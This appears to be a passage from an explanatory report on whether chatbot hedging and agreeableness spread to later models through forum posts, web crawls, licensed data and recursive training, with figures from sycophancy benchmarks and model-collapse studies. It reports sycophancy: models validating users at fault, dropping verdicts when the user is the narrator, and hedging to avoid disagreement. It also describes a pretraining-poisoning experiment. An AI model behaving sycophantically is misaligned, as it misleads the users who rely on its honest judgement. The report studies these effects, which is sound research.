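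A model's habits also depend on the kind of text it is writing. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X but Y" and similar constructions in text by three Claude models and by people. In speeches, the models used them about twice as often as people did (34 against 15 per 10,000 words). In informal question-and-answer writing, the models used them much less often than people on Stack Exchange had before 2022 (1.3 against 8.2). The samples are small, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. Still, the second result suggests that a habit found in marketing pages may not turn up in AI-written forum replies.

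### ELEPHANT: chatbots against Reddit's top comments

The most detailed comparison of agreeableness in chatbots and people, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses forum posts. The researchers built a benchmark, or standard test, of what they call social sycophancy. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect the user's face by affirming it or by not challenging it, even if the user has stated no opinion to agree with.

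The benchmark checks replies for three behaviours. *Validation* is emotional reassurance, such as "it's understandable that you feel this way". *Indirectness* is offering suggestions instead of saying what is right or what to do. *Framing* is accepting the assumptions in the user's question. GPT-4o judges whether each reply shows each behaviour, and it matched the majority of three human annotators 83% to 88% of the time. A model's score for a behaviour is its average difference from people over *N* prompts:

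*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ [*s*(model's reply) − *s*(human reply)]

Here *s* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Over 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models gave emotional validation in 72% of their replies and people did in 22% of theirs, so the average score is 0.50, or 50 percentage points.

Some reassurance is often appropriate when giving advice, so Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had agreed that the poster was at fault. They compared the models' replies with the top-voted human comments. The table shows how many percentage points each model was above or below the human comments.

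| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +76 | +87 | +34 |
| GPT-5 | +45 | +25 | +41 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +45 | +57 | +26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 | +28 | +40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | +31 | −21 |
| Average of all 11 | +50 | +57 | +34 |

The human baseline is unusually blunt. It consists of the top-voted comments on posts that readers condemned, in a subreddit for passing judgement, and these are probably harsher than typical comments. A chatbot would look less different beside an average reply on a home-repair forum. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but their age matters less than it might seem because their replies are already in the forums and the crawls.

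Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, object to any human baseline because a model may have different moral views from Reddit's. They instead compared each model with itself. They asked seven models to judge the narrator of an r/AmITheAsshole post, then sent the same post as if the user had written it. Models that had judged the narrator to be in the wrong dropped that verdict when replying to the user in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer.

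In a similar check in ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 conflicts from the other person's side. Readers had sided with the original poster in all of them. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. A wrongdoer's own account might also win over some human readers, but this finding and Li and colleagues' result together suggest that much of the gap is sycophancy.

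A related study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because The Decoder gives a human rate of 39% and puts the models 38 to 55 points above it. A 49% increase from 39% would be only 19 points.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time, whether measured by agreement or flattery. This is evidence against rapid growth from one model to the next, but developers have also been trying to reduce sycophancy, which could hide the effect of anything that increases it.

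### Whether chatbots hedge more than people

Researchers usually measure hedging by counting words from a list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "seem" and "unclear". A match doesn't count if a word such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it. This method is quick and consistent, but it misses hedges such as "it depends" and "I think", and it counts "you may park here" as a hedge even though "may" gives permission there.

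Direct comparisons disagree on whether models hedge more than people. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), three models used significantly more hedge words than human therapists did when answering the same kind of question. The models' answers were also longer, which alone would raise a raw count. In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), people running design meetings used 116 hedges, while a Llama model in the same role used 94. The measure also included words of empathy, but these were rare in the human turns. The difference was small, and the typical turn from either contained no hedge. People often say "maybe" and "I guess" when talking, so they may hedge a lot in meetings.

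*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted only markers of genuine uncertainty. Model text averaged 0.24 on its density measure, between two groups of human texts at 0.28 and 0.18. But the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably raised their average.

| Study | People compared with | Who hedged more |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) | Three models | Models |
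| *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) | Models told to be honest about uncertainty | Models fell between two human groups |
| *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) | Llama | People, slightly |

ELEPHANT's indirectness score shows a much larger gap, in a setting closer to a forum. When responding to requests for advice, people were indirect 21% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 78 percentage points higher, so nearly all its replies were indirect, while GPT-5's was only 32 points higher. Newer OpenAI models may therefore have less of this habit to pass on. But the judge looks for phrases that soften advice, such as "you might want to try", and a chatbot can use these even when it is completely sure that it is right.

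### Why hedging and agreeableness need separate measures

It is tempting to treat hedging and agreeableness as one habit of being too polite to commit. They can come apart, however. Suppose a member of the home-repair forum wants to patch a corroded water heater. These invented replies show the four combinations:

| | Goes along with the plan | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Without hedging** | "Brilliant idea, go for it!" | "No. Replace the tank." |
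| **With hedging** | "That could work, and it may depend on what feels right to you." | "I may be wrong, but a patch on a corroded tank probably won't hold." |

Chatbots hedge less when they flatter openly. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a small Llama model answer 25 prompts neutrally, then rewrite each answer three times to be increasingly sycophantic. Hedges fell from about six per thousand words to one after the first rewrite, and to almost none after the third. When the model rewrote the neutral answers to be less and less sycophantic, the rate stayed between four and six. The test is small, and its most sycophantic answers are absurd: they address users as "Most Illustrious Leader". Still, someone who tracked only hedge words would have concluded that the model was becoming more direct and perhaps more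 honest.

Sycophancy can also take the form of hedging. *Beacon* (2025) has a category for cautious language that implicitly supports what the user said by avoiding disagreement. This was the most common kind of sycophancy in two of the models it tested, Gemma 2 and Command R. Li and colleagues similarly found that models often avoided criticising a user by taking no position. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also lists hedged agreement, along with a kind of false balance in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. Counting hedging words can't distinguish any of these from honest doubt.

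Hedging can be a sign of good disagreement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives replies credit for hedging because a person who admits the limits of a claim is easier to argue with. The phrase "you're completely right" gets no credit for hedging under its scoring rules.

ELEPHANT counts indirectness as a form of sycophancy, but indirectness correlated only weakly with validation in the models' replies (about 0.2). Whether a reply reassures the user is therefore a poor guide to whether it also avoids a clear answer. If researchers added the two measures into one score, a model that flattered more and hedged less than its predecessor might appear unchanged.

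### Biased samples and people who write like chatbots

Studies of real forum posts depend on detectors, which pick out text that already sounds like AI. Fast-DetectGPT flags predictable wording. "Thank you so much for sharing this" is both predictable and warm, so the detector is probably more likely to flag a polite person by mistake than a rude one, and more likely to miss a chatbot told to be rude. La Cava and colleagues' strict cut-off worsens this bias because it keeps only the most typical AI comments. The extra praise they found may therefore be larger than the true difference.

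*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) studies political comments on Reddit and labels the 30% with the lowest "human" scores from a detector as AI-assisted. This method would label 30% of comments as AI-assisted even in a sample from 2015. The paper reports that these comments are longer, are more predictable and use more passive verbs, but it acknowledges the objection that such measures may rely on the same signals as the detector.

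Tests such as ELEPHANT don't have this problem, because the researchers generated the AI replies themselves. But these tests leave out people's choices about which replies to post. The extra warmth is the best-supported difference, because it appears both in replies researchers generated and in posts detectors flagged. How strong it is in the AI-written posts people publish remains uncertain.

People may also be picking up chatbot style. La Cava and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that AI is changing how people write, and Bestvater and colleagues' word counts don't show whether a "delve" came from a chatbot or from a person who picked up the word from one. If human writers are moving toward chatbot style, comparing AI and human posts from the same month will understate how much forum text has changed. A later model could then learn chatbot habits from posts that people wrote, even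 if every AI-written post were removed from its training data.

Human text from before ChatGPT can serve as a baseline, and Boggia used Stack Exchange answers from before 2022 this way. Researchers could do the same on r/AmITheAsshole by running ELEPHANT's judges on top-voted comments from 2019 and 2026. If the newer comments were gentler, researchers would still have to work out whether people had changed how they write or had started pasting in chatbot replies.

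## How many forum posts reach training data: audits of web crawls

Most comments on the open web never reach a training set. Researchers followed comments from a public crawl through the filters of an open training set, and only about one in 20 passed. Crawls also miss most of what people now write on Reddit, which blocks crawlers and sells its posts directly. Outsiders can't inspect those private feeds, so the best measurements cover blog comments and, less well, small forums.

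### Following comments through a real pipeline

The measurements come from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short test comments averaging 38 words. They then ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI. This is what their rates imply for 100,000 crawled pages:

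| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 134 |

Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text and removes menus and other elements outside the main text. Comments often appear among those elements, which is probably why more than a quarter of them are lost at this stage. Other pipelines use different extraction tools, some of which can be set to exclude all comments.

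The simple rules remove pages from blocklisted sites and pages with an unusual length, unusually long or short words, too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filter keeps a page if it contains at least two very common English words and a small model gives it a more than 65% probability of being in English. Finally, a classifier scores each page for quality, with a different cut-off for each topic. The pipeline also removes duplicate pages, but this made no difference to the result.

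With the original comments left in place, 7.2% of pages passed the last three filters, compared with 5.5% for the test comments. If extraction keeps real comments as often as test ones, the share of crawled pages whose comments reach the training set is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.18%

The share of the training set that has comments is higher than that, because the filters throw out most other pages too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of raw Common Crawl pages through the filters of three other open training sets. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's 15.3% and DCLM's 0.2%. If Dolma 3 keeps about the same share of pages as FineWeb, then pages with surviving comments make up 0.18 / 8.7, or about 2%, of its web pages. This is only a rough estimate because it mixes figures from two pipelines.

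Comments are also only part of a page. If they made up a third of the text on these pages and 5% of them were AI-written, AI-written comments would be about 0.03% of the training set. Surveys of Common Crawl by Pew's researchers and by Visokay and colleagues found AI text on between a tenth and a third of English pages. Unless the filters remove a far larger share of those pages than of pages with comments, training data from a public crawl contains much more chatbot text from articles and business websites than from comments.

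The estimate may be too low for forums, however. About 85% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comment software used WordPress, which mostly runs blogs and ordinary websites. Two common forum programs, phpBB and vBulletin, together accounted for less than 1%. A forum running on software the researchers didn't look for would not be counted. Extraction should also lose fewer forum posts than blog comments, because the posts are the main text of a forum page.

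### How filters can favour chatbot replies

Most filters keep or discard whole pages, so the chatbot's reply about the leaking water heater usually gets into a training set only if the rest of the thread does. A detector designed to remove AI text could remove the reply and keep the rest, but these filters were not designed for that.

C4, a training set from 2019, is an exception because some of its rules work line by line. One drops every line that doesn't end with a punctuation mark. That rule would delete "nah just replace it" from the home-repair thread and keep all four of the chatbot's paragraphs. A thread where a chatbot wrote one reply in five could end up mostly AI-written.

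Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested this rule and found that it removed about 30% of the text in their sample. They left it out of FineWeb because C4's other rules together gave better results and removed only about 7%. But FineWeb drops pages on which very few lines end with punctuation. This filter is presumably more likely to remove posts by people who type without full stops than posts written by chatbots.

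Quality classifiers may have a similar effect. To build a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, the same team had the chatbot Llama 3 rate about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier on these ratings and kept only the pages it scored at least 3, which removed 92% of FineWeb. The classifier would probably give a low score to a thread full of jokes and half-finished sentences, but it might pass one with several tidy explanations. DCLM's developers trained their classifier to favour text resembling popular answers on r/explainlikeimfive and a collection of example answers written mostly by chatbots.

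It isn't clear whether filters like these raise the share of AI-written posts in the forum text they keep. Researchers could test this by running an AI-text detector on the same threads before and after filtering.

Filters that check form can also let through text that makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page of machine-generated nonsense published to waste crawlers' time. One page is far too little to affect a model, but if nonsense can pass these filters, fluent and well-punctuated chatbot replies should pass easily.

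### FineWeb's test of crawls from before and after ChatGPT

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024) reports the best-known test of whether newer crawls make worse models. The company built the FineWeb dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and its researchers noticed that some snapshots produced better models than others. They trained two small models on each snapshot, each with about 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a random sample of 27 billion tokens. They then compared average benchmark scores by snapshot.

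The last few snapshots did well, so the researchers wondered whether chatbot text was helping. They didn't trust any detector to measure the amount of chatbot text directly, so they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "rich tapestry", "delve" and "certainly!". The combined frequency of these expressions stayed roughly level until a snapshot from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

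Hugging Face concluded that AI text didn't seem to do drastic harm, but cautioned that this might not hold for much larger models. That seems about right for the scores Hugging Face measured. The good scores don't show that AI text helped, because only a few of the 96 snapshots came after ChatGPT's release and the sites in a snapshot also change for other reasons.

They also say almost nothing about hedging or agreeableness. Penedo and colleagues list the eight benchmarks they used for FineWeb, which test things such as school science and common sense. All of them are multiple-choice. A small base model usually takes such a test without writing anything. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each of the listed answers and count the most probable one as its choice:

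choice = the answer *i* with the highest log *p*(answer *i* | question)

An invented test question reads, "To drain a water heater, connect a hose to (a) the drain valve or (b) the thermostat." One model might begin its own reply with "Great question!" and another with "The drain valve, obviously," but both are marked correct if they give (a) the higher probability. If learning from chatbot text raised or lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount, the choice wouldn't change.

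The team also chose benchmarks on which scores rose steadily during training and differed little between models trained on different random samples of the same data. These criteria are sensible for comparing datasets, but they don't select for benchmarks that measure tone. Researchers could look for a change in tone by having models trained on old and new snapshots continue the same forum threads, then counting hedges, praise and objections.

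### How much of it survives later training

A base model can learn something from web text and then lose most of it in later training. Graf and colleagues tested this on models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added text favouring one brand over a rival, up to 0.1% of the pretraining text, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

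The table gives the increase over a model of the same size that had not seen the added text, in percentage points, for the largest amount:

| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. If the same applied to chatbot habits in forum posts, a large model could pick them up in pretraining but show little of them after being fine-tuned into a chatbot.

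There is good reason to doubt that the result applies to agreeableness. Ordinary SFT examples contain little about which of two brands is better but many polite, helpful replies, so they could reinforce a warm tone while weakening an opinion about cars. The largest model tested is also tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that a trait in a base model need not reach the finished chatbot, but it doesn't show what happens to agreeableness.

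### Forums that block crawlers and sell their posts

Reddit has told all crawlers to stay away since mid-2024, so later Common Crawl snapshots should contain little of it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study which found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, important sources in C4 had also become fully off-limits to crawlers by 2024. They report that by July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet services company, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

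These figures cover websites of all kinds, and there is no comparable count for forums. Blocking may change which forums remain in the crawl as well as how many. Forums with active staff seem more likely to block crawlers and to delete chatbot replies, so the threads that crawlers can still reach might have a higher share of AI-written posts than forum threads in general.

Open training sets have come to depend heavily on pages that crawlers can reach. Dolma's first version, from 2023, included a separate collection of Reddit posts that ended in early 2023, so people wrote nearly all of them. Graf and colleagues report that 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl. All the documents in FineWeb and DCLM also come from it. For recent Reddit posts, licensed feeds matter more than crawls, and only the companies that buy the feeds know how they use them.

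Reddit's content deals were worth a total of $203 million when the company went public in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Stack Overflow announced its own agreements with Google and OpenAI the same year.

Reddit's licensing income is still growing. Quartz reports $39 million for the first quarter of 2026. In *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, Rijo (2026) reports $48 million for the third quarter in "other revenue", which includes licensing. That is 35% more than a year earlier, but only about 5% of Reddit's total revenue.

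The feeds may not continue in their present form. In its annual filing, Reddit (2026) expected to earn another $143.7 million from existing long-term contracts, mainly for licensing. It expected $118.9 million of this in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027, so the current deals seem close to running out.

Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks to replace the two companies' existing content deal. Reddit still had no new deal to announce by the following summer, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit was considering ending Google's access to its content for training.

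The Next Web says Reddit has more than 25 billion posts. At an assumed 40 tokens each, they come to a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth the size of FineWeb. Most of the archive is older than ChatGPT, so this estimate assumes that 1% of it is AI-written. The feeds could then carry roughly 10 billion tokens of AI text, or about 0.07% of a training set as large as FineWeb. That share is roughly twice the estimate for AI-written comments in a public crawl, but both depend on guesses. The share would be different if a developer used only the past year's posts or trained on the same posts several times.

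Reddit told investors, "We remove anything we deem bot content before sharing with anyone," according to notes from a question-and-answer session published by Dolphin Research. That might remove automated accounts, but it probably wouldn't remove a chatbot's answer that a home-repair enthusiast pasted into a reply, because a person runs that account.

Reddit posts may also reach developers without a licence. Reddit has accused SerpApi, a company that collects search results, of scraping its content and selling it to the AI company Perplexity for training. A judge has let most of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, but the ruling doesn't establish that the accusation is true.

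### Published chat logs

Some datasets consist of conversations with chatbots. ShareGPT was a website and browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations. In 2023, university researchers used about 70,000 of these conversations to train Vicuna, an early open chatbot. WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI helped produce, contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered people free access to the chatbot in exchange for permission to record and publish what they typed.

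Even a small chat log may affect a model more than a large number of forum posts. The chatbot usually writes most of the words in a log, so the AI-written share of the text is far higher than on any forum. Developers also tend to use such logs in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than in pretraining. Seventy thousand conversations would be a tiny part of a pretraining set, but fine-tuning on that many was enough to turn a base model into a chatbot that answered much as ChatGPT did.

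These logs label which messages the chatbot wrote, and usually which model it was. But people also paste parts of their conversations into forums and blogs, where those labels can disappear.

### Models that name the wrong maker

Chatbots sometimes give another company's name as their own. In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a user's request, saying it went against OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that xAI had accidentally included some of it in Grok's training data. This is the closest thing to a documented case of one chatbot's habits passing to another through web data, but outsiders can't check the explanation without seeing the training data.

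Models often misidentify their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model may claim to be ChatGPT for at least three reasons. It may have learned from ChatGPT replies on the open web. Its developer may have used another company's chatbot to write SFT examples, or trained it on a large number of a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. Or most of the text about chatbots in its training data may mention ChatGPT, which would make "I am ChatGPT" a likely way to continue a conversation with a chatbot, even if the data contains no ChatGPT replies. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) notes that many developers of models that misidentify themselves deny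 having copied another model but haven't published data to support this.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether leading models could tell which company's model had written a text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified most texts by Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it attributed nearly every text by their successor, Kimi K3, to Claude. It also attributed most texts by Alibaba's latest small Qwen model and by Grok 4.7 to OpenAI's GPT models.

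The paper connects the result for Kimi K3 with reports that Moonshot had distilled Claude shortly before the release. Distillation seems a more likely explanation than forum text. Chatbot replies build up on forums gradually and come from several companies' models, so they would probably shift a model's style slowly and toward a mix of those models' styles. They wouldn't easily explain a change from the style of Moonshot's earlier models to Claude's between one release and the next.

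A wrong name therefore shows at most that text by or about another chatbot affected the model. That text may not have come from a forum, and the model may not have picked up the other chatbot's hedging or agreeableness. A model that gives the right name may still have learned from another chatbot, since a developer can teach a model its own name with a few SFT examples and leave the rest of what it learned in place.

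## When a loop amplifies a trait: the mathematics

Training models on earlier models' output makes their writing less varied but doesn't by itself strengthen or weaken a habit such as hedging. For the habit to grow, something has to strengthen it in every generation, such as people's choice of which replies to post or the developer's preference training. Human text in the training set then limits the growth. In a simple mathematical model with an AI share of 13%, nearly all the growth comes in the first generation. The habit can grow past this limit if later training multiplies it instead of adding to it.

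### How models lose rare content

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes model collapse mainly to the finite samples that each model learns from. Models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly and because training methods are imperfect. Rare cases disappear from the models' output first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

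Suppose one reply in 1,000 on the home-repair forum recommends an unusual fix. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new replies. The chance that none of them mentions the fix is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the next model learns only from replies that leave out the fix, the fix is lost permanently. If the fix survives, it could be lost in a similar way in the next generation, and eventually only one kind of reply is left.

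Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance that a given kind is the last one left equals its original share. If 20% of replies hedge, about a fifth of such chains end with every reply hedged, and the rest end with none. The average hedging rate across many chains is still 20%, so hedging has no tendency to grow, even though every chain loses its variety.

They prove a similar result for a normal distribution, or bell curve. Take a sample from the curve, fit a new curve to the sample, sample from that one, and so on. The variance, which measures the curve's spread, eventually falls to zero. This is surprising, because the usual estimate of variance is correct on average. But the errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by half and the next underestimates it by half, the result is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. With *n* samples per generation, the typical variance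 after *t* generations is roughly

original variance × e^(−*t*/(*n* − 1))

With 101 samples, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. With 10,001 samples, the same loss takes 10,000 generations.

The mean of the curve also moves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the average error in this example grows without limit because the mean wanders at random, not because the variance shrinks. A few chains whose variance happens to grow dominate that average. In most chains, the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, so the mean gradually settles. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for looking at single chains, since developers can't afford to train many and average the results.

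This wandering is random in direction. If the curve describes how much replies hedge, a chain is as likely to become blunter as more cautious. Someone who followed only one chain could mistake random drift for amplification. Researchers can check by running several chains from the same starting point, because random drifts will go different ways.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling. Beam search may have caused some of the loss of variety, and chatbots usually use sampling.

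Complete collapse would also be very slow with web-sized datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of generations before collapse is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. Taken literally, this means developers could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Rare content would disappear much sooner, and the researchers expect models to lose some of it.

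### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most of these examples, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Real forums keep their old posts. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out how much this matters for linear regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each generation adds fresh random noise to the data. Let *E* be the first model's error, measured as the average squared difference from the truth. If new data replace the old, the error of the *n*th model is

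*E* × *n*

If new data join the old, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

Data from the *i*th generation make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they arrive, so their noise moves the model 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/*i*² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
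| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained chains of small language models on short children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the stories with model output each time, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this experiment shows that keeping the starting data helps, but doesn't show that human text in particular does. Adding output to the existing data worked less well for an image model. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

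Developers can't always train on everything that accumulates. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) looked at what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They concluded that the most realistic assumption is that developers train on a fixed-size sample of old and new data combined. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to level off in this case too, although nobody had proved it when they wrote.

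### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some definitions refer to growing error, others to shrinking variety or the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same result showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped increasing.

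*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally gives worse results than training on the same amount of real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) seems to contradict this by proving that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, provided that each generation has enough samples and some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

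The two positions are largely compatible, because error can be permanently higher and still stop growing. *Position* seems right that much of the dispute is about words. It isn't a neutral review, though, because Schaeffer and two of his three co-authors have argued elsewhere that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and one co-author also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*

Neither position says much about hedging or agreeableness, because both are about prediction error. The 1.645 limit depends on noise that is as likely to push the model up as down, so it partly cancels out. Suppose instead that human text has a hedging level *h* and every developer's later training adds the same amount *s*. If each generation adds an equal batch of chatbot text and people write nothing new, the *n*th chatbot's level is

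*h* + *s* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

This sum grows without limit, but slowly, reaching 2.9 after 10 generations and 5.2 after 100. A loop can therefore strengthen a habit while avoiding collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it. They list amplification of earlier models' artifacts as a separate phenomenon.

### Selection: when people post the replies they like

Someone on the home-repair forum may ask a chatbot for two versions of an answer and post the nicer one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a person compares several outputs and is more likely to pick the ones they prefer, and that the next model learns from those picks.

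As an invented example, suppose a chatbot writes warm and blunt replies, and a person who sees one of each posts the warm one three times out of four. If *p* is the warm share of the chatbot's replies, the warm share of posted replies is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.75 = *p* + 0.5*p*(1 − *p*)

A chain of models trained only on posted replies would go from 50% warm to 63%, 74%, 84%, 91% and then 95%. The gain shrinks as blunt replies become rare, because people then have less to choose between. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the more outputs differ in how much people like them, the larger the guaranteed gain in the next generation, until only the best-liked outputs are left. Selection reduces variety, as sampling error does, but it also moves the average.

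They also show that if people choose from a very large number of outputs, several generations of selection have the same effect as preference training (RLHF) in its idealised mathematical form, and more generations correspond to stronger RLHF. Forum members who post only the replies they like are in effect giving the next model unplanned preference training.

Human text also limits this. If half of human replies are warm and posted chatbot replies make up 13% of the corpus, the warm share in the example settles at about 52%. If chatbot replies make up 50% of the corpus, it settles at about 62%.

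Ferbach and colleagues tested selection on an image generator. When they favoured pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the generator produced little else within 10 rounds. When they instead favoured pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label, the kinds of picture it was more confident about became more common at the expense of others. The mix stayed roughly even when two thirds of the training pictures were real. Warmth could spread on a forum in the same indirect way if people chose replies that sounded helpful and those tended to be warm.

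Whether a trait grows or shrinks depends on what people like. On a forum whose members dislike flattery, selection would make posted replies blunter than the chatbot's average reply. Tastes may also change as people get used to chatbots. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that shift with the model, and finds that this changes where the loop settles.

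### Iterated learning: when the learner's own bias takes over

A habit can also spread without anyone choosing it. Griffiths and Kalish studied chains in which each person learns a language from the previous learner (*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, 2007). Each learner combines what they hear with a prior, which is a set of expectations about which languages are likely. After enough generations, the chain reflects only the prior, whatever language it started with.

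Suppose the prior is that 30% of replies hedge, and that it carries as much weight as 10 observed replies. Each learner sees 90 replies, so on average

next level = (90 × current level + 10 × 30%) / 100

If people hedge in 10% of replies, the first learner hedges in 12%, the tenth in 23%, and later ones approach 30%. More data slows the rise but doesn't change the 30% limit. Fresh human text lowers the limit. If only 13% of each corpus comes from the previous learner and people write the rest, hedging in the corpus settles at about 10.3%.

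A language model's design and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others, even though the model has no explicit prior. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether such biases build up as the theory predicts. They ran two models with about 7 billion parameters through 10 generations, restarting from the same base model each time so that only the data carried changes forward. One measure, of how consistently sentence structure matched meaning, rose for three generations to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a three-generation experiment would have shown only growth.

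Whether a loop amplifies a trait also depends on how the model chooses its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a set of photos that shows twice as many nurses as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most probable label calls everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. If the model instead samples labels in proportion to their probability, it calls two thirds of the people nurses, and the balance stays the same. Likewise, if people hedge in 60% of replies to some question, a chatbot that always gave the most typical reply would hedge every time.

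### A worked model: later training adds to the habit

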